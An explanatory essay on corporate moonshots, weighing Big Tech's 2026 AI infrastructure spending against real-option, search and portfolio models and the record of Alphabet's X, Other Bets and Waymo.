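# Corporate moonshots and transformative AI: are high-risk, high-payoff bets sound for large technology firms?

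## What is a corporate moonshot, and what are technology firms betting on AI?

A corporate moonshot is a project that a company takes on despite a small or unknown chance of success, because the potential payoff is large enough to justify the attempt. The name comes from the Apollo programme, which landed people on the moon in 1969. Google did much to popularise the word in business, and in 2010 it founded a laboratory, now called X, to work on such projects. X defines a moonshot as the intersection of a big problem, a radical solution and a breakthrough technology. That definition leaves out the cost and the odds of success, which mostly determine whether a bet is sound.

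The largest technology firms are spending far more on artificial intelligence than any laboratory of this kind ever cost. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend more than $700 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Some of that money is for serving customers who are already waiting, and some is for trying to build machines that could change the whole economy. Nobody knows whether or when that attempt will succeed.

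### Moonshots, incremental research and large investments

Incremental research improves something that already works, such as a search engine or a chip. Most such projects deliver a little and very few deliver a lot. Moonshots have much higher variance, meaning their results are spread more widely around the average. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of bringing in $4 billion. Its average return is $200 million, twice the cost, but it has a 95% chance of losing the entire $100 million. An incremental project that reliably turns $100 million into $200 million has the same average return and almost no variance.

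A real firm also wouldn't know the 5% in this example, because a new technology has no track record for estimating its odds. If the true chance is 2%, the average return drops to $80 million and the project is a bad one, but the firm may be unable to tell 2% from 5%.

A firm's total capital spending is a poor guide to how much of a gamble it is taking. A warehouse or a data centre with signed tenants can cost billions and still be a fairly predictable investment. Amazon's capital spending covers warehouses and robots for its retail business, as Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025) points out, while spending at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft goes overwhelmingly to data centres.

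### Contained moonshots and company-scale bets

A contained moonshot is one the firm could lose entirely without harming its main business. One example is Makani, an Alphabet company that tried to generate electricity with kites. Alphabet closed Makani in 2020, and Alphabet's advertising business carried on as before. A company-scale bet is one so large that its failure would damage the firm's finances, such as Alphabet's current spending on AI infrastructure.

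*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) analyzes the company's accounts for July to September 2026, which support putting Alphabet in that class. Capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, was $51.4 billion. That was 40% of revenue, up from 23% a year earlier, and 121% of the cash from operations. Free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares, and it bought back no stock.

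This quarter probably overstates the strain, because taxes, inventory and other short-term items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure was about $132 billion, or roughly 104% of the $127.1 billion its operations produced. Alphabet also made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter, so bankruptcy is a remote prospect. But the definition requires only damage, and the stronger evidence for that is what Alphabet has committed to spend later. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes figures from the company's October call with analysts of $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases that have yet to begin and other obligations. Together they exceed the $1,003 billion of total assets on Alphabet's balance sheet. The commitments run over several years and include energy and inventory that Alphabet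 might need or resell in any case, but writing off a large part of that sum would do noticeable damage to any firm.

Microsoft was the only one of the four firms that still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's was minus $2.1 billion that quarter. Amazon's free cash flow over twelve months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). In *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), S&P Global Ratings forecasts that free operating cash flow across the six largest "hyperscalers", the firms that run the biggest cloud data centres, will be negative in both 2026 and 2027.

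The line depends on the firm as much as on the project. Microsoft could absorb a $10 billion loss that would bankrupt most companies. A project can also cross the line as it grows. Google Brain, the deep-learning group that helped make Google a leader in AI, began inside X.

Much of the reasoning in favour of moonshots assumes that each one is small enough for the firm to absorb its failure. A firm with fifty small moonshots can let most of them fail, rely on the few that succeed, and stop any one of them at little cost when the evidence turns against it. A company-scale bet happens once, so no other attempts can make up for a failure, and the firm has already committed to paying for the buildings before it learns whether the bet is working. A good record with small projects such as kites and balloons is therefore weak evidence that a firm will handle a trillion dollars of commitments well.

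### What the firms are trying to build

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers any kind of system that has this effect. Technology firms more often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, a system that does such work better than any person. Either might be transformative, but so might a collection of narrower systems that spread through every industry. An AGI that cost too much to run might change little for years.

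Alphabet has been the most explicit about its priorities. On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, management told analysts that computing power goes first to frontier AGI development and then to Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the call. The same order applies to TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Meta named its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, after its goal. The division released its first frontier model, meant to be among the most capable anywhere, in October 2026.

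The firms mostly tell investors a more ordinary story. Fitzgerald counted mentions of "superintelligence" on the October calls and found none from Amazon or Alphabet. Amazon's management called its cloud business, AWS, "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Management believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars of revenue within five to ten years. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Meta's Muse AI is expensive to run, but management expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and profitable once revenue has grown.

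None of this is a published estimate of what the money will earn. Warwick Business School's *The biggest bet in history*, by the strategy professor Loizos Heracleous, calls the spending "a collective act of conviction" and contrasts it with a net present value calculation, in which a firm discounts its expected receipts for delay and risk, then subtracts the cost. Heracleous relies on executives' public remarks, such as Mark Zuckerberg's that a much larger investment is "very likely to be profitable". The firms may well have private calculations. But Amazon's trillion dollars is a forecast of revenue, and a firm can reach a revenue target and still earn a poor return on its spending.

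### How much they are spending

The table shows capital expenditure for 2025 and guidance for 2026 as of the third-quarter reports. The 2025 figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the guidance comes from Fitzgerald's October count on the same site. The percentages are calculated from these figures.

| Firm | 2025 ($bn) | 2026 guidance ($bn) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
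| Alphabet | 91.5 | 195–205 | 113–124% |
| Amazon | 134.7 | about 220 | 63% |
| Meta | 72.2 | 135–145 | 87–101% |
| Microsoft | 118 | about 170 | 44% |
| Total | 416.4 | 720–740 | 73–78% |

The table uses calendar years for Microsoft, whose financial year ends in June. Microsoft's guidance fell by $5 billion between July and October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the drop is not a sign of caution. Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's count of Amazon's actual spending also includes finance leases, so Amazon's real increase is probably a little larger.

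Other counts give different totals. Bloomberg put the same four firms' 2025 spending at $359 billion, about $57 billion lower, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). The treatment of leases probably explains much of the gap. Bloomberg's figure for a decade earlier was $31 billion. Visible Alpha, an S&P Global service that gathers analysts' forecasts, puts technology infrastructure spending at $404 billion in 2025 and forecasts $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, as Gerut reported. Those totals may cover a different group of firms, since S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) follows five companies. It cites a consensus that they will spend another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Growth rates are safe to compare only within one series, but every series shows spending rising by roughly three-quarters or more in a single year, and the firms have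 hinted at another increase in 2027.

Capital expenditure also excludes much of what the firms have committed to spend. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will pay rent on the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. The four firms and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, including leases and energy contracts as well as data centres, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026).

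### How much of the spending is a moonshot

These totals leave out most researchers' salaries, which are operating costs, and include a lot of spending unrelated to research, so they don't show the cost of a research programme. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%, of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter. AWS rents computing to other businesses, which use part of it to run ordinary software with no AI in it.

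It is hard to estimate even roughly how much goes to research, because the companies break down their spending in other ways. Amazon divides its figure by business. Alphabet divides its technical spending by type of asset, with about 65% for servers and networking equipment and 35% for data centres. In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, named two main purposes for the spending, computing power for the research laboratory Google DeepMind and "significant cloud customer demand" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Knowing how much goes to each would settle a large part of the question, but the published figures do not show this.

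Technology firms already have customers for their computing capacity. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48%. Building capacity that customers have already contracted to use is an ordinary investment, however large. Building more because demand is expected to keep growing at this pace is riskier, though the extra capacity would still earn something if growth slowed. The moonshot is the computing power and staff that a firm devotes to building AGI, because years of work could yield no product that pays for them.

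These uses share the same machines, so if DeepMind's research stalled, Alphabet could rent the idle chips to cloud customers and recover a substantial part of what it spent. A kite company that fails leaves much less to sell. But customers want the chips largely because AI keeps getting better. A disappointment serious enough to empty the research clusters would probably weaken cloud demand in the same months, so the chips would rent for less just when Alphabet needed the income. The research alone might be small enough to count as a contained moonshot, but Alphabet's exposure to AI as a whole is company-scale.

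### Three senses of "sound"

Whether such a bet is sound depends on whose interests count and what the bet is for. For shareholders, a bet is sound if its expected return is higher than that of the next-best use of the money, after allowing for risk and for the harm that failure would do to the rest of the firm. It should be judged on what the firm could have known when it committed the money, not on how it turned out. Share prices are only a rough guide. Alphabet's stock fell by almost 13% on the day after its October results, a loss of some $500 billion in market value, but Chittum cites both its AI spending and slower search growth than analysts expected as reasons for worry. Microsoft, which also had enormous AI costs, rose by about 4% after its report.

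A bet is sound as a research strategy if it brings transformative AI closer, or does so more reliably, than other ways of using the same people and machines. Soundness in this sense is only loosely connected to profit. A firm could run a poor research programme and still do well by renting out its chips, or make a great discovery and earn little from it because rivals copy it within months. Soundness depends instead on how many different approaches the money supports and how readily the firm drops one that is failing.

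Whether a bet is sound for society depends on its effects on everyone, including people who own no shares and never chose to use the product. They may gain even when investors lose money, because a company that overbuilds can leave behind cheap computing for everyone else. They may also suffer harm that never appears in the firm's accounts, from accidents, misuse, or AI systems that their makers cannot control. Unlike a shareholder's loss, which cannot exceed the value of the shares, this harm has no set limit.

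## When does it pay a firm to choose the riskier project?

If two projects have the same average return, most owners would prefer the more certain one. The riskier project becomes the better choice when the firm can act on what it learns, by dropping a project that is going badly or choosing the best of several results. The firm then loses only what it has already spent, while its gain can be many times larger.

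### Why a wider spread can raise a project's value

A technology might need $1 billion of research and then $9 billion of construction, for a finished product worth $8 billion on average. A firm that had to commit the whole $10 billion at the start should reject the project.

Suppose the research will show, with equal odds, whether the product is worth $2 billion more or $2 billion less than the $8 billion average. The firm would build only after good news, when it would spend $9 billion on a product worth $10 billion. Because the chance of that $1 billion gain is one half, the research is worth $0.5 billion, which is still less than it costs. If the spread is instead $6 billion either way, good news means a product worth $14 billion and a gain of $5 billion. The research is then worth $2.5 billion, well above its cost. The average hasn't changed, but the wider spread makes the research worth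 more because the firm gets the larger gain after good news and avoids the larger loss by not building after bad news.

This two-stage structure comes from *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, Weitzman, Newey and Rabin's critique of proposals for an American "crash program" to make liquid fuel from coal. The two stages cost K₁ and K₂, the average reward is R, and the first stage moves the estimate of the reward up or down by σ. A firm that must commit to both stages at the start needs R to exceed K₁ + K₂. If R is lower, a firm that can quit after the first stage should still begin when R + σ exceeds 2K₁ + K₂, so a large enough σ can make the project worth starting.

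Weitzman and colleagues then applied a version with continuous review to data from mid-1980. In their base case, a $10 billion subsidy programme was worth continuing even if they expected coal fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than oil, because the programme would remove so much uncertainty about the cost. They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be as good as an unlimited number. So a firm needs a real opportunity to quit before it has spent most of the money, but not constant review.

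Economists call such an opportunity a real option, after the financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy something at a set price. Option value is the value of being able to continue, expand or abandon a project after learning more. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, give the example of a seismic test for oil, which is cheap and informative enough that paying for it can make sense even when the company expects drilling to lose money. They assume that benefits follow a bell curve and that uncertainty shrinks in step with the remaining cost. Under these assumptions, continuing can be worthwhile even if the expected benefit before costs is zero, provided the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the remaining cost.

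Uncertainty can also be a reason to hold back. In *R&D Option Strategies*, Smit and Trigeorgis treat research as an option to commercialise later, so it can be worth funding even if it looks unprofitable on its own. But they also say that when demand is uncertain, a firm may do better to delay even a project that looks profitable today, unless starting early would give it an advantage over rivals. High uncertainty therefore favours doing cheap research first and delaying construction.

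### Which project to try first

The best-known argument for trying long shots early comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). In its example, a research department is considering two new production processes, alpha and omega, and will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing.

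At an interest rate of 10% per period, the department should develop omega first, even though developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker, with a better worst case and less variance. But starting with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the department can stop without paying for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if omega fails. If it starts with alpha and saves 100, it has no reason to develop omega, so it never finds out whether omega would have saved 240.

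Weitzman turns this into a general rule by giving each project a reservation price, which is the reward already in hand that would make the firm indifferent between stopping and trying that project. The firm tries the project with the highest reservation price first, and stops once its best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every untried project. If a project costs c and immediately pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation price is R − c/p. A $1 billion project with a 5% chance of $40 billion has a reservation price of $20 billion, while a $1 billion project with a certain payoff of $2 billion has a reservation price of $1 billion. The firm therefore tries the long shot first, even though both projects have an expected gain of $1 billion.

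However, starting with omega improves the plan by less than 1%, and a department that could fund only one attempt should choose alpha. If every project would lead to the same prize, R is the same for all of them, and the firm should first try the one with the best odds per dollar, without favoring long shots. This roughly describes a firm choosing among several technical routes to the same AI system. The rule also assumes that projects are independent, that the firm can't quit one halfway, and that it is indifferent to risk. Weitzman called many of these assumptions unrealistic and offered the rule as a rough guide to planning.

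### Fifty small bets or one large one

A firm can often keep every success instead of only the best one, in which case the number of projects matters more than their order. Suppose it funds fifty independent projects at $1 billion each, and each has a 5% chance of being worth $40 billion. On average, 2.5 succeed and are worth $100 billion in total, so the expected gain after costs is $50 billion.

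The chance that all fifty fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 20%, and the firm then brings in $40 billion and takes a $10 billion loss. The firm makes a profit if two or more succeed, which has a chance of about 72%.

If the firm instead puts the same money into one $50 billion project with a 5% chance of being worth $2,000 billion, the expected gain is still $50 billion, but the firm has a 95% chance of losing its whole investment. The standard deviation is about $436 billion, compared with $62 billion for the fifty projects. Splitting the money doesn't change the expected gain, but it makes a result near that figure much more likely.

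How much this matters depends on what a $50 billion loss would do to the firm. One special case of Weitzman's model concerns a gold-mining machine that may break down after any mine and end all further digging. The best order starts with the mine that offers the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. By the same logic, a firm that would be crippled by a $50 billion loss should leave the single large project until last, because failure would also stop it from trying the smaller ones.

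Drug development is a parallel case. Lo (2021), in *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, describes a typical cancer drug as a $200 million investment with a 5% chance of a payoff worth $12.3 billion ten years later. The expected return is 11.9% a year, but the standard deviation is 423.5%, and when Lo describes such an investment to finance students, usually none of them would take it. A fund holding 150 independent projects of this kind would have the same expected return and a standard deviation of 34.6%, but it would cost $30 billion.

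Investors have been slow to try this at scale. *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates a $12.5 billion fund that would pay for an average of about 25 approved drugs and return 12% a year to its shareholders. Its working example, the Global Health Investment Fund, raised $108 million and backed roughly a dozen companies with products in late-stage development. Unusually, the largest technology firms could pay for fifty $1 billion projects without raising money from outside investors.

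### What a few huge successes do to the odds

The fifty-project portfolio is unrealistic in that every success is worth the same $40 billion. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight datasets on inventions and innovations by firms and universities, and found that the top tenth of each sample captured 48% to 93% of total returns. In a companion article, *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) report top-tenth shares of about 50% for new drugs, 60% for venture-backed start-ups, and 81% to 93% for patents.

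They also followed 110 technology companies that sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. An investor who put $1,000 into each would have had $534,580 at the end of 1995, about 6.5% more than from investing the same total in the NASDAQ index. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, made up 39% of the $534,580. Their first search had missed Microsoft, where $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. Including Microsoft would have put the portfolio about 31% ahead of the index.

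Skewed payoffs greatly reduce the worked portfolio's chance of making a profit. If the average success is still worth $40 billion, with nine successes in ten worth $4 billion and the tenth $364 billion, the expected gain remains $50 billion. But to make a profit, the firm effectively needs one of the giant successes, and its chance of getting at least one from fifty projects is only 22%. It would need roughly 250 projects, costing $250 billion, to get back to a 72% chance of profit.

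Scherer and Harhoff conclude that a programme with many failures may still be a good one, and that even a large portfolio remains very risky. In most of the data sets, Scherer and colleagues found that the largest payoffs became rarer only very slowly as their size increased. If that pattern continued without limit, the average payoff would never stabilise, however many projects an investor added. This is probably too pessimistic, since a log-normal distribution, which does have a stable average, fitted most of the samples better. Either way, a firm can't conclude much from a decade in which fifty moonshots produced nothing big, or from one in which a single project paid for all the rest.

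### When the projects share an assumption

The weakest part of the calculation is treating the projects as independent. Suppose all fifty rely on one scientific or commercial assumption, which has a 25% chance of being true. Each project has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each project's overall chance of success is still 5%, and the portfolio's expected gain is still $50 billion, but the chance that every project fails rises from about 8% to 75%.

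A firm that looked at the projects one by one wouldn't notice the difference. Even the correlation between any two of them is only about 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. Adding more of these projects doesn't help, because even a thousand of them would all fail 75% of the time. The firm needs projects that rely on a different assumption.

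Lo's cancer fund has the same weakness. Lo and Siah found in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects* that such a fund becomes less attractive when the projects' results are correlated, though it remained promising for investors at moderate correlation. Results are probably less correlated among drugs for unrelated diseases than among fifty projects that all need AI to keep improving.

A shared assumption can even be an advantage for a firm that can run its projects one at a time. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should start with a project whose result is highly correlated with those of the others, because it also provides information about them. Suppose the firm runs its fifty projects this way. Each failure makes the assumption less likely to be true, but a single success proves it, and each remaining project then has an expected gain of $7 billion. The firm's best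 policy is to give up after fourteen failures in a row, when it has lost $14 billion instead of $50 billion. Its expected gain is about $74 billion, more than from fifty independent projects, whose results provide no information about one another.

That calculation ignores time, and fourteen large projects in sequence could take decades. Running them in small batches would keep part of the benefit. A firm that fears losing to a rival may start all fifty at once and find out about the shared assumption only after paying for all of them.

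### What an early test is worth

The firm can also learn during each project and stop early if a prototype shows that the project will fail. Suppose the prototype uses the first $0.1 billion of each $1 billion project, exposes 80% of the failures, and never wrongly flags a project that would have succeeded. Since 95% of projects fail, the firm stops 76% of all projects after spending $0.1 billion on each, and spends the full $1 billion on each of the other 24%. The expected cost per project is 0.76 × $0.1 billion + 0.24 × $1 billion, or about $0.32 billion.

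For fifty independent projects, the expected cost falls from $50 billion to about $16 billion, and the expected gain rises from $50 billion to $84 billion. One success is now almost certain to cover the total cost, so the chance of a profit rises from 72% to 92%. The table compares this version of the portfolio with the earlier ones, using the original payoff of $40 billion per success.

| Version | Expected gain ($bn) | Chance of a profit | Chance that nothing succeeds | Loss if nothing succeeds ($bn) |
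|---|---|---|---|---|
| One $50 billion project | 50 | 5% | 95% | 50 |
| Fifty independent projects | 50 | 72% | 8% | 50 |
| Fifty with a shared assumption, all at once | 50 | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| Fifty with a shared assumption, one at a time | 74 | 24% | 76% | 14 |
| Fifty independent projects with prototypes | 84 | 92% | 8% | about 14 |

The prototype also makes it less important for the firm to estimate the odds accurately. Without one, a project needs at least a 2.5% chance of success to be worth its $1 billion cost, so confusing a 2% chance with a 5% chance is an expensive mistake. With the prototype, the break-even chance falls to about 0.7%, so the firm should go ahead whether the true chance is 2% or 5%.

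Real tests reject some good projects, but this one would still be better than no test even if it wrongly stopped a third of the projects that would have succeeded. It is worth much less if managers ignore the result. One way to make them act on it is a kill criterion, a condition fixed in advance under which the firm stops a project.

Prototypes help a single large project too, but less. If the $50 billion project had a $5 billion prototype of the same quality, its expected gain would also rise to $84 billion. The firm would still lose money 95% of the time, though usually only $5 billion.

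### Getting people to take the risk

A firm's owners might want fifty long shots while each of its managers wants to avoid running one, because a single project has a 95% chance of failing. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) cites a survey in which most financial executives said they would pass up a worthwhile project to avoid missing the current quarter's earnings forecast. It also cites a study that found senior managers in conglomerates are reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters may move the money elsewhere. So the power to stop projects early, though very valuable in the worked portfolio, can discourage people from proposing them.

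In each period of Manso's two-period model, a worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success or try a new one whose chance is unknown. Suppose the familiar method works half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance to 80%. A worker who wants as many successes as possible over both periods should try the new method first, even if its initial chance is only about 38%, because the worker can keep using it if it succeeds and return to the familiar method if it fails.

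Ordinary performance pay discourages people from choosing the riskier project because it punishes the likely early failure. In Manso's model, the best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. It pays more for failure followed by success than for success followed by failure. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people towards familiar methods. This suggests that a firm can combine tolerance for failure with kill criteria by stopping failing projects quickly while keeping the people who ran them and not penalising them for the result.

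The best-known field evidence comes from academic biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder. HHMI funds people more than projects. It appoints them for five years at a time, is lenient at the first review, and winds funding down gradually if it does not renew. The comparison group had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but relied mostly on grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which are shorter and pay for projects specified in advance. The researchers weighted the groups so that their earlier records matched, then compared how each group's output changed.

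Appointment by HHMI raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. If HHMI had simply picked rising stars, those scientists should have published more good papers without more failures. One would expect more results at both extremes from people who had started to take bigger risks.

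The study can't rule out every other explanation. HHMI chooses its investigators and may see promise that a publication record doesn't show. The extra money or prestige it gives them could also lead to more highly cited papers without any change in attitudes to failure. And citations are a poor guide to profits. The result supports funding talented people patiently on a scale of millions of dollars, where a laboratory can survive a failed experiment, but it has little bearing on whether to spend $50 billion on a single project.

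### Does a data-centre programme meet the conditions?

Together, these models and studies support choosing the riskier project when a firm can make many independent bets, afford to lose them, and stop each one before spending most of the money. Experiments inside a data centre can meet these conditions. Many are small, they can test different ideas, and a laboratory can end one in an afternoon and use the machines for another.

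The building programme itself spreads risk much less well. A firm may build dozens of data centres, but nearly all of them depend on demand for AI computing continuing to grow, so they resemble the fifty projects with a shared assumption. Building in several regions protects the firm against a local power shortage but not against a general fall in demand. The likely results are less extreme than in the example, because demand can fall short of expectations without vanishing, and part of the capacity already has customers.

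Some firms can afford risky projects more easily than others. Microsoft's operations still covered its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet's did not. Alphabet would survive a bad outcome, but it has already committed so much spending that it might have to give up other projects, as in the gold-mining example.

In principle, a firm can stop a building programme partway. Most of the money goes on equipment, and a firm can finish a building before filling it with chips, so it can stop at that point with most of the money unspent, unless it has already signed contracts for the equipment. But a prototype is valuable because it gives information, and a firm learns almost nothing about whether AI will be profitable from putting up a building. It learns that from customers and research results, and their timing doesn't depend on the construction schedule.

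The machines also keep some value if the original plan fails. If the single $50 billion project failed but the firm could rent out the equipment for half of what it had paid, its loss would be $25 billion and the project's expected gain would rise to about $74 billion. If the cause of the failure also halved the rents, the loss would be $37.5 billion. A firm can reduce this risk by ordering chips only as customers sign up for them, but it would then have less capacity if AI suddenly became far more useful, and would be making a more ordinary investment.

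## How have earlier corporate moonshots turned out?

Most of the corporate moonshots with a public record lost money, but a few became valuable enough to change the overall result. Alphabet's record is the fullest because the company reports its riskier businesses separately, in a segment called Other Bets, which lost about $51 billion from 2015 to 2025. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of X's first project, may now be worth more than twice that, but it took 17 years to reach that value. The figure is investors' estimate of Waymo's worth, not money Alphabet has received.

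### How X picks and drops projects

Astro Teller, who runs the laboratory X, says in *Bringing Moonshots to Market* (2026) that it evaluates hundreds of ideas a year and aims to produce a few world-changing ones each decade. Even at 200 ideas a year, that would be roughly one success in 500. In a talk that VoiceTube transcribed, he said that to go forward, each project must be able, at least in principle, to become a business on Google's scale or to bring Google that much value.

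Teams at X start with the part of the problem most likely to make the project fail, and X rewards people for ending their own projects, so most failures are inexpensive. Foghorn, for example, was an attempt to make fuel from seawater. The chemistry worked, but the team had set a target cost in advance as a kill criterion and couldn't see how to reach it soon enough, so X ended the project in 2016. X gave up an earlier plan to carry freight by airship because even the prototypes would have cost too much.

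X has been slower to end projects whose technology worked. Loon, which tried to provide internet access from balloons in the stratosphere, became an Alphabet company in July 2018 and closed in January 2021, about ten years after the work began. Makani, the kite company, became a separate business only a year before Alphabet closed it, saying that the road to market was "longer and riskier than hoped". Engineers had already shown that both machines could fly. The remaining doubts were about customers and costs, which a prototype does much less to resolve. Loon's laser links became Taara, now an independent company operating in more than 20 countries.

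X's successful projects used to join Google or become Alphabet companies. More recently, X has begun to turn some of them into outside start-ups, with Alphabet keeping a large stake. Series X Capital, an independent venture fund that backs only X projects, has invested in a supply-chain software company, a construction software company and Taara. Teller explains that projects in fields such as fish farming made little sense inside Google. Money was probably a reason too, since The Hustle, citing Bloomberg, reported that X was laying off dozens of people and looking for outside investors while Alphabet cut costs. Outside funding is a useful check because someone other than Alphabet has to believe in the project, but the check is weaker when the main investor exists only to fund X's projects.

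### What Other Bets has cost

The table gives the results that Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* reports for the last three full years, in billions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other Bets revenue | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Other Bets operating loss | 4.1 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Alphabet-level costs, net | 9.2 | 10.5 | 16.8 |
| Operating income of the whole company | 84.3 | 112.4 | 129.0 |

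Over the three years, Other Bets lost $16.1 billion, equal to about 5% of Alphabet's operating income. Alphabet's earlier annual reports show losses of about $34.5 billion more from 2015 to 2022, for a total of about $51 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the segment lost another $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

This total is a rough measure of what Alphabet's moonshots cost. The segment has included businesses that never passed through X, such as a broadband provider, and Alphabet has moved companies in and out of it. An operating loss also differs from cash spent, because it includes pay in shares. About $2.1 billion of the 2025 loss was a charge for employee compensation at Waymo. That charge rose because Waymo had become more valuable, which explains part of that year's jump in losses.

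### What Waymo is worth

Waymo accounts for most of the value of the Other Bets that have known valuations. Analysts thought it was worth about $30 billion five years ago, according to Fortune (2026). *Alphabet* (Fóri, 2026) reports that Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion in February 2026, and by December was discussing an employee share sale at about $140 billion.

Waymo's service has grown quickly, providing 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, and by October it operated in 15 American cities. It had about 4,000 cars then and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to 东方财富网's *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来五倍* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor.

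But the $126 billion valuation comes from a deal in which Waymo's parent, Alphabet, was probably the main buyer. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) puts Alphabet's share of the new money at $13 billion, which leaves about $3 billion from everyone else. Outside investors led the round, so the price reflects more than Alphabet's own opinion of Waymo. But they paid for only a small share of the company, and nobody has shown that all of it would sell for $126 billion.

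Lenders have been more cautious. Waymo's first loan, $5 billion in October 2026, reportedly carried an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark (Dina, 2026, *Complement our equity financing with debt*). A lender gains nothing extra if Waymo becomes enormous, so the rate mostly reflects the risk that Waymo can't repay.

Regulators can also change the outlook quickly. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, and that this was its second safety-related halt to freeway rides in California that year. The talks at $140 billion came after the order, so at least some investors seem to regard the problem as temporary.

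At Waymo's February valuation, Other Bets has probably paid for itself on paper, but not by a wide margin. Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) describes Alphabet as its majority investor. If that means Alphabet owns more than half of Waymo, its stake is worth over $63 billion, which is more than the segment's $51 billion of losses. However, Alphabet could have earned a return on that money elsewhere. Compounded at 10% a year, the losses come to about $80 billion by the end of 2025, and Alphabet would need to own about 64% of Waymo to break even. The true hurdle is lower, because outside investors covered some of the losses and Alphabet can set losses against its taxable profits. The segment's other companies are also worth something. A fall of half in Waymo's valuation could still reverse the result.

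### Did Google Brain pay for X?

Google Brain began inside X in 2011 as a small project on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. In its best-known early experiment, a network running on 16,000 processor cores learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube images. The group soon moved into Google's main research organisation.

The claim that Brain alone repaid the cost of X comes from an interview that Teller gave *The New York Times* in early 2015. 9to5Google's *Astro Teller* quotes him as saying that Brain was producing value for Google "comparable to the total costs of Google X". The same article summarizes this as enough to offset the cost of the entire laboratory, and later versions often say that Brain more than covered it. Teller gave no figures, and it is unclear whether he meant one year's value and costs or the totals up to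 that point.

The claim is arithmetically plausible, because a company with billions of users can earn a great deal from a small improvement. In 2014, Google's revenue was $66 billion, and Other Bets, the segment that includes X, had an operating loss of $1.9 billion. If better speech recognition, image search and advertising had raised Google's revenue by 3% at little extra cost, the gain would have matched that loss.

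It is much harder to say how much of that gain Google owed to X. Microsoft and Baidu took up the same methods at about the same time without a moonshot laboratory, and Google had the data and computers to do the same. Most of Brain's growth also came after it left X, and Google paid for it. X probably deserves credit for an early start, which may have been worth a lot, but no published figure separates the value of that start from what Google would have gained anyway.

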